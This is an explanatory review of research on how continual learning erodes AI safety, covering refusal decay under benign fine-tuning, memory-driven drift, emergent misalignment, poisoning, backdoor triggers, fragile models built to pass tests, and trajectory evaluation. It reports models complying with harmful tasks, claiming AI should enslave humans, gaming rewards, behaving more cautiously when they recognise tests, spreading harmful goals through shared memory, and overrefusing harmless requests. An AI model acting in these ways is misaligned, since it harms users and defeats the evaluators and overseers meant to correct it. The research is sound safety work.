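A model that starts answering harmful requests may have lost the capability to recognise them, or it may still recognise them but have a weaker propensity to refuse. The refusal rate falls in both cases.

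Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in eight chat models. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of those models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

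A probe gives each request a score. Its separation is

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average scores for harmful and harmless requests and σ is the typical spread within each group. At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, the 84 weakened models kept a median of only 38%, compared with 87% for the others.

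The weakened models therefore still encoded the information that a request was harmful. A probe can't prove that a model uses this information, but the result is strong evidence against forgetting as the explanation. So a system could become less safe and still pass a test of whether it recognises danger.

### The argument that safety can erode without an attack

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a system that learns during use could gradually lose its safety training. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

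1. The weights that produce safe behaviour are among the weights that learning changes.
2. Nobody chooses the data from everyday use to preserve safe behaviour.
3. Learning can therefore weaken safe behaviour even if nobody attacks the system.

The Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. When it refuses a request, users sometimes object, for example by saying that they are security professionals testing a system. Many are telling the truth. If updates reward user satisfaction, the assistant learns that people who object are usually legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less often.

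An example with invented numbers shows why more data would not solve the problem. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who push back are legitimate and 5 are malicious. Helping a legitimate user is worth 1 unit, and helping a malicious user does 100 units of harm. Giving in to all 100 has a net value of 95 − 500 = −405, but the assistant receives 100 positive reactions because the malicious users are satisfied too. The proportion of legitimate users may also fall once malicious users discover that pushing back works.

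The scenario is a thought experiment, but its premises can be tested. Some of the change it describes might be desirable, because security professionals need help.

### Whether safe behaviour has its own weights

The Initiative writes that there is "no firewall" between safety weights and capability weights. Experiments suggest that safety is more concentrated than this implies, though still not separate from capability. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured which directions of change in an adapter's weights most affected safety-related answers. On average, about eight directions per layer accounted for 90% of the variation, whereas ordinary training data produced no such concentration.

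Strictly blocking updates along those directions did not fully preserve safety. The safety score fell from 91.4 out of 100 to 79.6 after three rounds of training, which suggests that safety depends on more than those directions. The important directions also move as the model changes. Removing the step that finds them again after each round lowered the full SafeAnchor method's final score from 85.2 to 80.1.

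Freezing one part of a model does little to preserve its tested behaviour if training changes another part. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three speech models while keeping their audio encoders fixed. The models became less likely to refuse harmful spoken requests because the training changed the language model behind the encoder.

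The first premise is also too narrow, because safe behaviour can weaken even when no weights change, as the experiments on stored experience below show.

### How harmless data weakens refusals

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals, and how much depends heavily on the kind of data. When Cao and colleagues trained adapters for their seven main models on general instructions and coding requests, refusals weakened in 54 of 63 cases. Training on school mathematics or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the mathematics raised harmful compliance in one model by 23 to 35 points. A likely reason is that general instruction data teaches a model to begin a helpful answer to almost any request. Everyday conversations with an assistant are more like that data than like exam questions.

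The damage is also hard to predict and can happen quickly. With the same model and data, a different random seed changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites tests in which refusals dropped sharply within five training steps, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites cases in which the effect levelled off after as few as 100 examples.

The choice of training examples can greatly affect how often a speech model complies with harmful requests, even when every example is harmless. Kimi-Audio, one of the models Roh and colleagues tested, originally complied with 4.6% of harmful spoken requests. Compliance rose to 5.4% after training on a random quarter of a set of harmless spoken questions, and to 32.7% after training on a random three-quarters. After training on the quarter worded most like harmful requests, it rose to 87.1%.

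Whether the training data was audio or text also mattered. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings raised its harmful compliance from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training it on transcripts of the same recordings lowered it to 2.1%. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on transcripts usually weakened safety more than training on recordings. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a safety test in text also covers speech. All the harmful requests used a single synthetic voice, so the exact rates may not carry over to real speakers.

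Roh and colleagues conclude that the speech models still detect harm but stop refusing, while in text models, they say, training overwrites both abilities. Cao and colleagues' later measurements contradict the claim about text models. The evidence from Qwen2.5-Omni's internals is also weak, because the original model complied with only one of the 520 harmful requests used to define its refusal signal.

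### From one round of training to gradual learning

Most of these experiments train a model once, whereas a deployed system might update hundreds of times. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) came closer to gradual learning by training two models on programming, summaries of German news and science questions in all six possible orders. Compliance with harmful requests was higher after every sequence than before it. On average, it rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B. Three rounds of training on programming data alone also made both models less safe.

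The decline was not always steady. In one sequence, Mistral's harmful compliance rose to 72.9% after the second task and fell to 57.9% after the third. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on task order. Guo and colleagues found a much steadier decline when they trained Llama-2-7B on medicine, law, programming, finance and science. Its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, 61.5, 43.6, 32.7 and finally 24.9. Across six orderings of the first three subjects, the final score ranged only from 40.5 to 44.9. The two experiments used different tasks and measures, so it is unclear how much the order of real updates would matter.

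These results are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but not of how fast it would work in a product. The experiments may overstate the danger because their training data usually contains no refusals, while a live stream would include occasions when the system refused and the user accepted it. A developer can also use smaller updates and test each one, as Cursor does. But the experiments may also understate the danger, because five rounds are few compared with a year of updates, and a reward for user satisfaction could push directly against refusals, which a set of science questions does not.

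Cao and colleagues limit their claims to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers, whereas Cursor's loop reinforces the model's own successful outputs. The models in these sequential experiments were also small and fairly old.

### Erosion through stored experience

The closest experimental match to learning in use involves agents that keep records of their work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on seven language models carry out harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. The agents stored lessons from each task and retrieved them later, but their weights never changed. The team then gave the agents harmful tasks.

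All seven models became less safe. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that some of the agents carried out. In the control, extra instructions of the same length replaced the stored experience.

| Agent's model and setting | Before learning | With stored experience | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, websites | 37.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, websites | 17.0 | 22.0 | 17.0 |
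| GPT-4o, household | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, household | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |

The control rules out longer inputs as the main cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the change to records that describe how to complete tasks but seldom when to stop. Retrieving more records made the agents less safe, and none of the models returned to its original level as learning continued.

However, part of the increase came from greater capability. Some agents had failed at harmful tasks because they produced commands in the wrong format, and the stored examples fixed this. In the household setting, this fix was the main cause in 38.9% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched from a safe to an unsafe response. In those cases, the agent may have been just as likely to attempt the harmful task before it learned anything.

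Drift through memory can also be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a particular incident in an agent's records can trigger this drift, whereas the decline from retraining is gradual. In a hospital, a single note that a patient's alarms are "usually nothing" could change the assistant's behaviour at the next reading.

### Adapters and continued safety training

An operator can recover the tested model by removing an adapter, but the adapter offers little protection while it is active. In Guo and colleagues' study, the safety score fell from 91.4 to 24.9 with ordinary adapters. O-LoRA, which keeps new tasks from overwriting old ones, raised the score after three subjects only from 43.6 to 48.7. Cao and colleagues found that training all the weights generally weakened refusals more, so adapters may still limit the damage somewhat.

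A developer can also continue safety training alongside new learning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each set of 5,000 task examples and minimised

L = L_task + βL_answers + αL_match

L_answers trains the model to reproduce supplied safe answers, which include refusals of harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones. L_match keeps the model's output scores on those examples close to the original model's. The team switched each term on or off by setting β and α to 1 or 0. The table shows percentages averaged over three task orders. "Needless refusals" are refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

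| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: needless refusals | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Tasks and safe answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Tasks and matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Tasks and both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on safe answers nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests but made Mistral refuse most of the difficult harmless ones. Training to match the original model preserved its strengths and its faults, so which method is better depends on how safe the original model was.

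The second row is also relevant to the Initiative's scenario. Ordinary training made Llama far less likely to refuse harmless requests, which most users would see as an improvement. A developer who tracked only user satisfaction could miss that Llama also became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Image models also refuse harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which one form of safety training raised a model's refusals of such requests from 21% to 95%, and another raised them to 64%. A larger share of harmless examples can reduce needless refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado increased that share from 30% to 50% in two task orders, Mistral's needless refusals fell by 11 to 15 points, but its harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6 points.

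### Limits on each update

SafeAnchor blocks most of each update along the directions that affect safety and penalises changes in the model's answers to a set of safety examples. After each round, it also tests the model on 200 harmful requests and adds safety training if the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% from its original level. With these measures, the safety score was still 85.2 after three subjects and 81.6 after five. Performance on the first three subjects was only 1.3 points below ordinary training.

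The score still fell by about two points per subject. At that rate, it would fall by about 40 points over 20 subjects, although nobody has tested a sequence that long. SafeAnchor's penalty compares each version's answers with the previous version's, so many small permitted changes can add up. Its refusal test compares each version with the original model, so it can catch some of that accumulated change.

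The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar policy limit, with automatic re-evaluation when a system moves too far from its tested state. Like average accuracy, D can hide the changes that matter most. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the refusal rate for those requests falls from 99% to 79%, the system's behaviour changes in only 0.002% of all cases. A useful limit would therefore need a separate threshold for rare but dangerous inputs.

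Developers can also filter the learning data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) leaves out examples that would cause unusually large updates. This preserved safety well in Qwen models and modestly in Llama-3.1, but required 51% more computation. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) instead changes the original safety training so that later fine-tuning weakens its effects less.

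A written instruction may be the easiest remedy. When Roh and colleagues instructed their most damaged speech models to refuse harmful requests, compliance with those requests fell to nearly zero on the main test. This is consistent with the finding that the models could still detect harm.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to programming, 20% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After the same training, the more capable GPT-4.1 gave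 misaligned answers about 50% of the time.

Training on secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that models generalise from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as from its content.

Emergent misalignment is different from a model becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A test for one problem can therefore miss the other.

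Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that harmful training switches a model to an evil persona. Before any such training, they measured how closely the model's internal response to a question resembled its response to the training data. The closer the match, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training. The rank correlation between harmfulness and the distance between the two internal responses averaged −0.73. Rewriting the training data in a different format, such as turning advice into code, cut the effect by about half on average.

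The correlation leaves much unexplained, and the automated judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. If the pattern holds, developers could predict which behaviour to test after an update. But a bedside assistant that learned from bad medical advice would probably change most on medical questions, the questions it is mainly used to answer.

Misalignment from narrow fine-tuning may be easier to detect when questions include images. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on photographs of faces paired with racist descriptions. They asked it unrelated questions and had another model score the worst of three answers from 0 to 100 for misalignment. The average was 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text-only questions. With the smallest adapter, the scores were 39.1 and 1.2, so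 a text-only test would have found almost no misalignment. The image and text questions differed, which may explain part of the gap. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it.

### Losing control of generalisation

Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but in continual learning the tasks come from whatever work users bring. A sales assistant that learns from completed sales might become more manipulative, and one that learns from user engagement might come to favour holding users' attention over accuracy.

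Emergent misalignment is laboratory evidence that lessons from a narrow task can spread to other behaviour in this way. Betley and colleagues also cite work in which learning to exploit a reward led to wider misalignment, so reward gaming like Composer's could have side effects beyond the task. Whether ordinary use of a deployed product would cause this remains conjecture, because the experiments mostly used data full of bad examples, while real usage data would mix them with many good ones.

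### Reflecting on goals

An agent that reasons about how to achieve a goal may also question whether part of that goal is worth pursuing. It might then treat its separate values as special cases of a simpler and broader one, a process known as value systematisation. For example, the bedside assistant might start with separate rules about preventing falls and respecting patients' wishes. If it concluded that both serve the aim of minimising harm, it might begin to discourage a patient from walking to the window.

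Such reasoning matters more under continual learning because an agent could save its conclusion and apply it to later patients. Every step of this route is conjecture. Researchers disagree about whether an agent's reflection would extend to its most general goals, since it can reason about methods without questioning its purpose. Reflection could also improve an agent's values. If the conclusions are stored as text, people can at least read them.

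### Spread through shared memory

Many copies of a model can work at once, and a shared memory lets one copy influence the others. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in 20 constructed scenarios. In 71% of runs, an agent with a harmful goal stored it, and a later, well-behaved agent adopted it and acted on it. The rate fell to 34% when another model checked the memory. Without the memory tool, it was still 11%, because some agents passed the goal on through ordinary files.

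The experiment provides good evidence that harmful goals can spread through memory, but no evidence that agents develop such goals unprompted. The researchers wrote the harmful goal into the first agent's instructions, and nothing spread without those instructions.

Training data can pass traits from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers and removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining data could still make another model misaligned. A person reading a shared learning stream might therefore find nothing wrong with it.

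Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that long-term memory could turn an occasionally misaligned AI into a consistently misaligned one. An AI with long-term ambitions has a reason to pass them on, because other copies could then help achieve them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as a real example of traits spreading during use. However, the episode may not show one copy influencing another, since many copies could have reacted to the same posts or instructions.

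Redwood Research considered it still quite unlikely that models would deliberately spread misalignment, because models at the time were poor at long-term planning and at avoiding notice. It expected these limitations to lessen as models improved. Among the company risk reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos discussed misalignment spreading during use.

### Poisoned learning streams

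Poisoning means deliberately adding material to the data a system learns from so that it learns something harmful. A system that learns from a camera or microphone is more exposed than one that learns only from its developer's files, because anyone within sight or hearing can add to its data, even without having an account or speaking to the system directly.

A small share of harmful training data may be enough to misalign a model. Gulati and Raval report that their image-and-text model's misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 39.1 when 10% of its training examples were harmful, and to 70.7 when all of them were. However, they give the same score and margin of error for the 10% mix as for their smallest adapter trained entirely on harmful data, so one of these results may be a copying error. The experiment also used a prepared training set rather than data collected during use. An attacker in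 a hospital room would control far less than 10% of the data pooled from many wards, but perhaps much more of the data that a single patient's assistant learns from.

Poisoning can also go undetected in tests. Betley and colleagues produced models that behaved badly only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. The 71% rate of spread through memory is also relevant to attacks, because a later agent reads a planted goal the same way whether a person or another agent put it there.

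Checking each item separately for harmful content gives only partial protection. The memory check left about half of the successful runs intact, and the recordings that did the most damage in Kimi-Audio were harmless on their own. A bedside assistant could reduce the risk by learning only from staff whose identity it has confirmed, but it would then miss corrections from patients and their families.

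## What a test before release can establish

Suppose a hospital plays 1,000 recorded emergencies to the imaginary bedside assistant, and the assistant calls a nurse every time. If the recordings are a fair sample of real emergencies, the hospital can be 95% confident that the assistant misses fewer than 0.3% of them. This result is for the assistant as tested, so applying it to next month's patients also assumes that the assistant will still behave the same way.

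Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this assumption as invariance, meaning that the system stays the same over time and across users until a developer or user deliberately changes it. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) adds that many alignment and evaluation methods assume a single static model.

### The expiry argument

Fazl Barez set out the problem in an article that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in January 2026. A safety institute receives a model from its developer, tests it and writes a report, and then the developer releases the model. The report describes the product people use because the institute tested that same model. Barez argues that continual learning breaks this link. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

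1. A test shows how a system behaves in the state in which evaluators tested it.
2. The result applies to a later state only if the system still behaves in much the same way.
3. Continual learning changes the state after the test, in response to events the evaluators did not choose.
4. Nothing in the test limits how far these changes can move the system's behaviour.
5. The test alone therefore can't establish how the system will behave after it has learned.

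The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, because a developer can build a limit on a system's later behaviour into the way it updates, even though asking the system questions sets no such limit. Even on this argument, testing before release is clearly useful for establishing a starting point.

Barez's argument is about changes to weights, but its premises also apply to stored notes. Notes are easier to test before release because they are extra input to a frozen model, whereas the weights that later training will produce don't exist yet. An evaluator can add a note saying that a patient's alarms are "usually nothing" and see what the assistant does. The evaluator can't try every possible note, but can at least choose the worrying ones.

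Besides the erosion of refusals, Barez describes two ways a coding assistant's test results could become unreliable. The assistant could learn how to exploit security flaws from researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, so that an earlier finding of limited ability is no longer true. It could also learn to recognise evaluators' formal, systematic questions and respond to them more cautiously. Repeated tests would then keep producing good results while behaviour in ordinary use got worse.

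A system that learns from every interaction also learns from its tests, which is a problem when testing is frequent. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off. Even then, the results influence which updates the developer keeps. Suppose a set of tests wrongly passes 5% of unsafe updates, and a developer submits one variant after another until one passes. If the errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 unsafe variants will pass.

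### How long a result lasts

How well a test result still describes a learning system depends more on the number and size of the updates since the test than on the time that has passed. A system that learns nothing for a month is as well tested as it was before. Barez writes that such a result has a "half-life", but there is no evidence that it loses half its value in each fixed period.

Let q(n) be the assistant's miss rate after n updates, and suppose no single update can raise it by more than ε. Then

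q(n) ≤ q(0) + nε

If the hospital tolerates a miss rate of 1% and its test shows that q(0) is below 0.3%, it has a margin of at least 0.7 percentage points. If ε is 0.01 points, the result holds for at least 70 updates. At one update every five hours, as in Cursor's loop, that is about two weeks.

This bound assumes that every update makes the assistant worse. If harmful and helpful updates were equally likely and independent, they would partly cancel out, and the typical change would grow only with the square root of the number of updates. The typical change would then reach 0.7 points after about 4,900 updates, or almost three years. Learning from silenced alarms would be closer to the worst case, because it keeps changing the assistant in the same direction.

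Developers can rarely limit ε directly and more often limit the KL divergence between the outputs before and after an update. By Pinsker's inequality, an average divergence of κ on a set of inputs means the failure rate on those inputs can change by up to √(κ/2). Even a limit of κ = 0.0002 permits a change of one percentage point in a single update, which is more than the hospital's whole margin.

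Limiting the size of each change to the weights gives even less assurance, because equal steps can have growing effects. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers a theory of how this happens. Training on an unrelated task may at first move the weights almost at right angles to the few directions that most affect safe behaviour, but the curvature of the new task's error function can bend the path towards them. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time t. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it increases at least in proportion to

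λγ²t⁴

where λ measures how sharply behaviour changes along the sensitive directions and γ how strongly the new task bends the path towards them.

If the assistant's miss rate followed such a curve and rose by 0.01 points over the first ten updates, a straight-line forecast would show the hospital using up its margin after 700 updates, when fourth-power growth would use it up after about 29.

The theorem covers only the early part of a continuous training run on one task and assumes the model starts out optimal for the safety skill in question. A live stream of varied experience may not meet these conditions. The main experiments, on two small text models, tested other parts of the theory and confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. A score for how far an update moved along those directions mostly separated dangerous training sets from harmless ones when training changed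 all the weights, but not when it used adapters. The theory is therefore a good reason to distrust reassuring results from the first few updates, but it can't yet predict how long the result of a test before release will stay valid.

### Identical answers, different responses to training

Two networks can give identical answers to every question and still respond very differently to the same update. For example, a network that computes f(x) = w₂w₁x returns its input unchanged whether its weights are (1, 1) or (0.1, 10), so no test of its answers can distinguish the two versions.

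Now train each version for one step on the input x = 1 with target t = 2. The loss is ½(y − t)², where y is the output, and the step size is 0.01. Both versions output 1, so the error y − t is −1. The gradient is −w₂ for the first weight and −w₁ for the second, which gives the updates

w₁ ← w₁ + 0.01w₂ and w₂ ← w₂ + 0.01w₁

| Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
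| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.01, 1.01) | 1.02 |
| (0.1, 10) | 1 | (0.2, 10.001) | 2.00 |
| (0.01, 100) | 1 | (1.01, 100.0001) | 101.00 |

A large second weight causes a large change in the first weight, then magnifies the effect of that change on the output. The middle version looks like an excellent learner because it reaches the target in one step, while the last version overshoots the target by 99.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a much more general result. If two successive layers have weight matrices W₁ and W₂, inserting an invertible matrix A and its inverse leaves their product unchanged:

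(W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁) = W₂W₁

Every answer stays the same, but the gradients now depend on A. A forbidden answer is an output that the network must never give to a particular input. Under mild conditions, for any forbidden answer and any update data, however harmless, some choice of A makes the network give that answer after a single training step on that data. The conditions rule out special cases, such as data on which the network already makes no error and so has nothing to learn.

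Black-box testing, which examines only inputs and outputs, therefore can't certify that a model will remain safe after even one update, however many questions the evaluators ask. The number of possible hidden failures also grows with the size of the network. If the layer between the two matrices has h units, one update can produce up to h − 1 forbidden answers at once.

The theorem proves that such networks exist but does not show how common they are. To see whether large models could behave this way, Bakman and colleagues built fragile versions of two text models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. These versions did well on standard tests of safety, honesty and privacy but failed after one training step on harmless instructions. On one set of harmful requests, the fragile 3-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 95.4% of the time before the step and 8.5% after it. The original model's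 rate fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%. The fragile models also began to give false answers and reveal information they had withheld.

After 200 steps on the same harmless instructions, the fragile model still gave safe answers only 18.5% of the time. The damage was much smaller when the update data differed greatly from the data the team had used to build the model; one step on school mathematics left the rate of safe answers at 92.3%. With steps a tenth as large, the team could not produce a model that passed the tests before an update and failed them afterwards.

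Bakman and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such models. They think milder versions may arise naturally, such as misalignment after many harmless updates, which fits the evidence that fine-tuning can weaken refusals. They acknowledge that their fragile models did not match safe ones on every input, so a thorough enough test might have exposed them. But a dishonest supplier that knew a test's questions could train a model to pass it. The result is therefore most relevant to a hospital that buys a model from a supplier it can't fully trust and then lets the model learn.

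A developer who tests each new checkpoint before release can catch the failure after an update, but the effect of the next update is again uncertain. The theorem also applies less strongly to in-context and storage-based learning, because evaluators can give a frozen model the same context or notes it would receive in later use.

### Guarantees and checks inside the model

Bakman and colleagues conclude that certification has to examine the weights, the update rule or the behaviour after an update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses both the weights and the update rule. The software calculates a region around the tested weights in which every setting meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an old task. Whenever training would move the weights outside this region, the software brings them back inside. The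 guarantee therefore holds whatever data the system learns from, which answers the fourth premise of the expiry argument.

In the simplest version, the region gives each weight a minimum and a maximum, and the software passes these ranges through the network to find the lowest and highest possible outputs. For the network with weights (1, 1), letting each weight vary by 0.05 in either direction keeps the output for x = 1 between 0.90 and 1.10. For (0.1, 10), the same variation allows anything from 0.50 to 1.51. The calculation distinguishes the two networks even though they give the same output for every input before their weights change.

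The method also has to allow for the limited size of the test set. For an error rate measured on N examples, one version of the guarantee with confidence 1 − β requires a safety margin of

√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the worst rate anywhere in the region must therefore be no more than 6.1% on those examples.

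Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues obtained useful guarantees for recognising handwritten digits and small photographs, detecting hate speech and judging the sentiment of reviews in several languages. But the calculated ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. In the photograph experiment, the later tasks trained only the final layer. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the idea to agents that learn which actions to take. All such guarantees cover only the written requirement, on inputs like those in the test. For example, a hospital with a guarantee of accuracy on recorded alarms would still not know how the assistant will treat a frightened patient.

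Barez suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind safe behaviour survive learning. If researchers knew the 50 or so internal features that make a model refuse, they could check those features after every batch of updates and perhaps catch decay before the model's behaviour changed. The proposal depends on tools that do not yet exist, since current methods describe a fixed model.

What a check can establish also depends on which mechanisms it covers. A check on whether a model recognises harmful requests would have passed the weakened models in Cao and colleagues' experiments. *When Safety Routing Breaks* traces the damage to late layers that connect recognition to the response. It also finds that safety training makes the model less sensitive to small weight changes, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates sensitivity in those late layers. If so, a check at release could miss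 a weakness that only later updates create.

### Trajectory evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system learns as well as how it behaves at release. Evaluators would map the kinds of behaviour a system can reach and how likely each is. They would then forecast the trajectory of a particular deployed copy, which is the path its behaviour takes as experience changes its state.

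The map would come from a sandbox, a controlled environment in which many copies of the system learn over many sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, simulate users who react to the system's outputs, or let the system choose what to do next. Feedback can come from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection. At regular intervals, evaluators pause learning to test each copy's capabilities and propensities, which produces a series of measurements along its path.

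Existing benchmarks provide part of the evidence needed before release. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems built on language models improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering, forecasting disease outbreaks and strategic games. The tasks within a field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase, that a system can learn and reuse. The results are good evidence about useful learning, but a system could get better at coding while becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. None of the six fields involves live conversation or video.

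Evaluators also have to decide what to measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often. Few test suites would have checked for this. A sandbox therefore needs people to read or watch samples of ordinary behaviour, as well as planned tests.

Data from the sandbox can then train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts how a deployed copy will change. Each training example pairs the system's state and its upcoming inputs with the behaviour that evaluators measured later. In deployment, the monitor might estimate a 10% chance that, within a week, an assistant will stop calling nurses when a patient's oxygen is low. Its forecasts should be calibrated, so that events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Longer forecasts are harder because the system's behaviour changes the inputs it receives.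 Early work has predicted a language model's behaviour as evidence builds up in its context, but forecasting months of changes to weights or notes is a much larger problem.

Trajectory evaluation is a proposal, and the main argument for it is that the alternatives are weak. Ideally, evaluators would test a system after every update. That is possible for a shared model that changes every few hours, but not for 1,000 bedside assistants that each learn from a different patient every day.

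### Small differences and multiple end states

Two features of learning systems could defeat trajectory evaluation. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state or the inputs grow exponentially. If two states start a distance d₀ apart, then after time t they are about

d(t) = d₀e^(λt)

apart, where λ is a positive number called a Lyapunov exponent. Better measurement then helps very little. If differences double every session, measuring the state 1,000 times more precisely extends a reliable forecast by only about ten sessions. Weather forecasting has this problem even though meteorologists understand the governing equations well.

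A system can also have several attractors, end states that draw in nearby trajectories. A sandbox test may miss the others if all its copies settle into one. The bedside assistant could have two attractors even with a simple learning rule. Suppose nurses leave 40% of its alarms for a certain pattern unsilenced, and once it has raised four, it stops raising alarms for that pattern if the unsilenced share falls below 25%. The chance that nurses silence all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. At least that share of initially identical assistants would stop raising these alarms and, with none left to learn from, never resume.

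Rare end states are especially hard to find. If one assistant in 1,000 becomes dangerously quiet, a sandbox test of 300 independent copies has only a 26% chance of producing a case. A manufacturer with 5,000 assistants in use should expect about five cases. An attacker could make these states more common by searching for inputs that lead to them, and the bad behaviour might persist long after the attack ends.

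Evaluators can demonstrate chaos with one pair of diverging trajectories, or find another attractor with a single trajectory that ends there. To rule out either, they would need to know every region the system could reach. Randomness can free a system from a shallow attractor, but it does not prevent chaos. User feedback can either steady the system or deepen a bad attractor.

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not show that current assistants have either problem to a serious degree. They recommend trajectory tests on today's systems to find out, and designs that make learning easier to predict. One such design uses a contractive update rule, which brings nearby states closer together:

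d(U(z), U(z′)) ≤ c · d(z, z′), with c < 1

Here U acts on both states with the same inputs and feedback. If c is 0.9, any difference between the states shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 44 updates. Such a rule prevents small differences from growing and the system from settling into different end states under the same experience. But useful lessons fade along with mistakes unless later experience repeats them, which conflicts with the aim of retaining old skills. Another design stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and a third pauses or undoes learning when a monitor can no longer track it.

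### Objections to trajectory evaluation

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that every general-purpose learning system could be chaotic or have many attractors, but they argue that only experiments can settle the question. That is a fair response to the claim that forecasting is pointless, but it gives a hospital no reason to rely on a forecast now.

Others argue that continual learning adds nothing new, because evaluators already can't test every agent that users build around a language model. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that those agents have the same problem and need the same kind of evaluation. They would keep output filters, which can block harmful answers however the system came to produce them, but expect the filters to miss new abilities and tendencies or catch them too late. Monitors tuned to the original model may also raise false alarms about behaviour the model has since learned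 to perform safely.

Some evaluators already fine-tune models before release to see what they could become, which is close to mapping possible behaviours. According to the paper, these exercises do not use information about the particular deployment. This seems to be a difference of degree, and existing fine-tuning tests would be a sensible starting point for a sandbox.

Researchers in traditional online learning test a system after every step. Pacchiardi and colleagues object that general-purpose systems have too many tasks and too many individually adapted copies for this. Their objection is much weaker for a narrow system with one shared model, such as a factory inspection tool, where repeated testing may be simpler and more reliable than forecasting.

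### A sandbox for the bedside assistant

The bedside assistant would need test sequences in which speech, video and sensor readings belong to the same event and arrive at the right times. A useful sequence might start with a nurse saying that a patient's target oxygen saturation is 88 to 92%. Over the next few simulated days, the patient's speech becomes slurred, the room darkens each evening and an oxygen sensor works loose. A new patient with a higher target then takes the bed. The sandbox would test whether the assistant still applies the first patient's target, and whether it has learned to treat all low readings as sensor faults.

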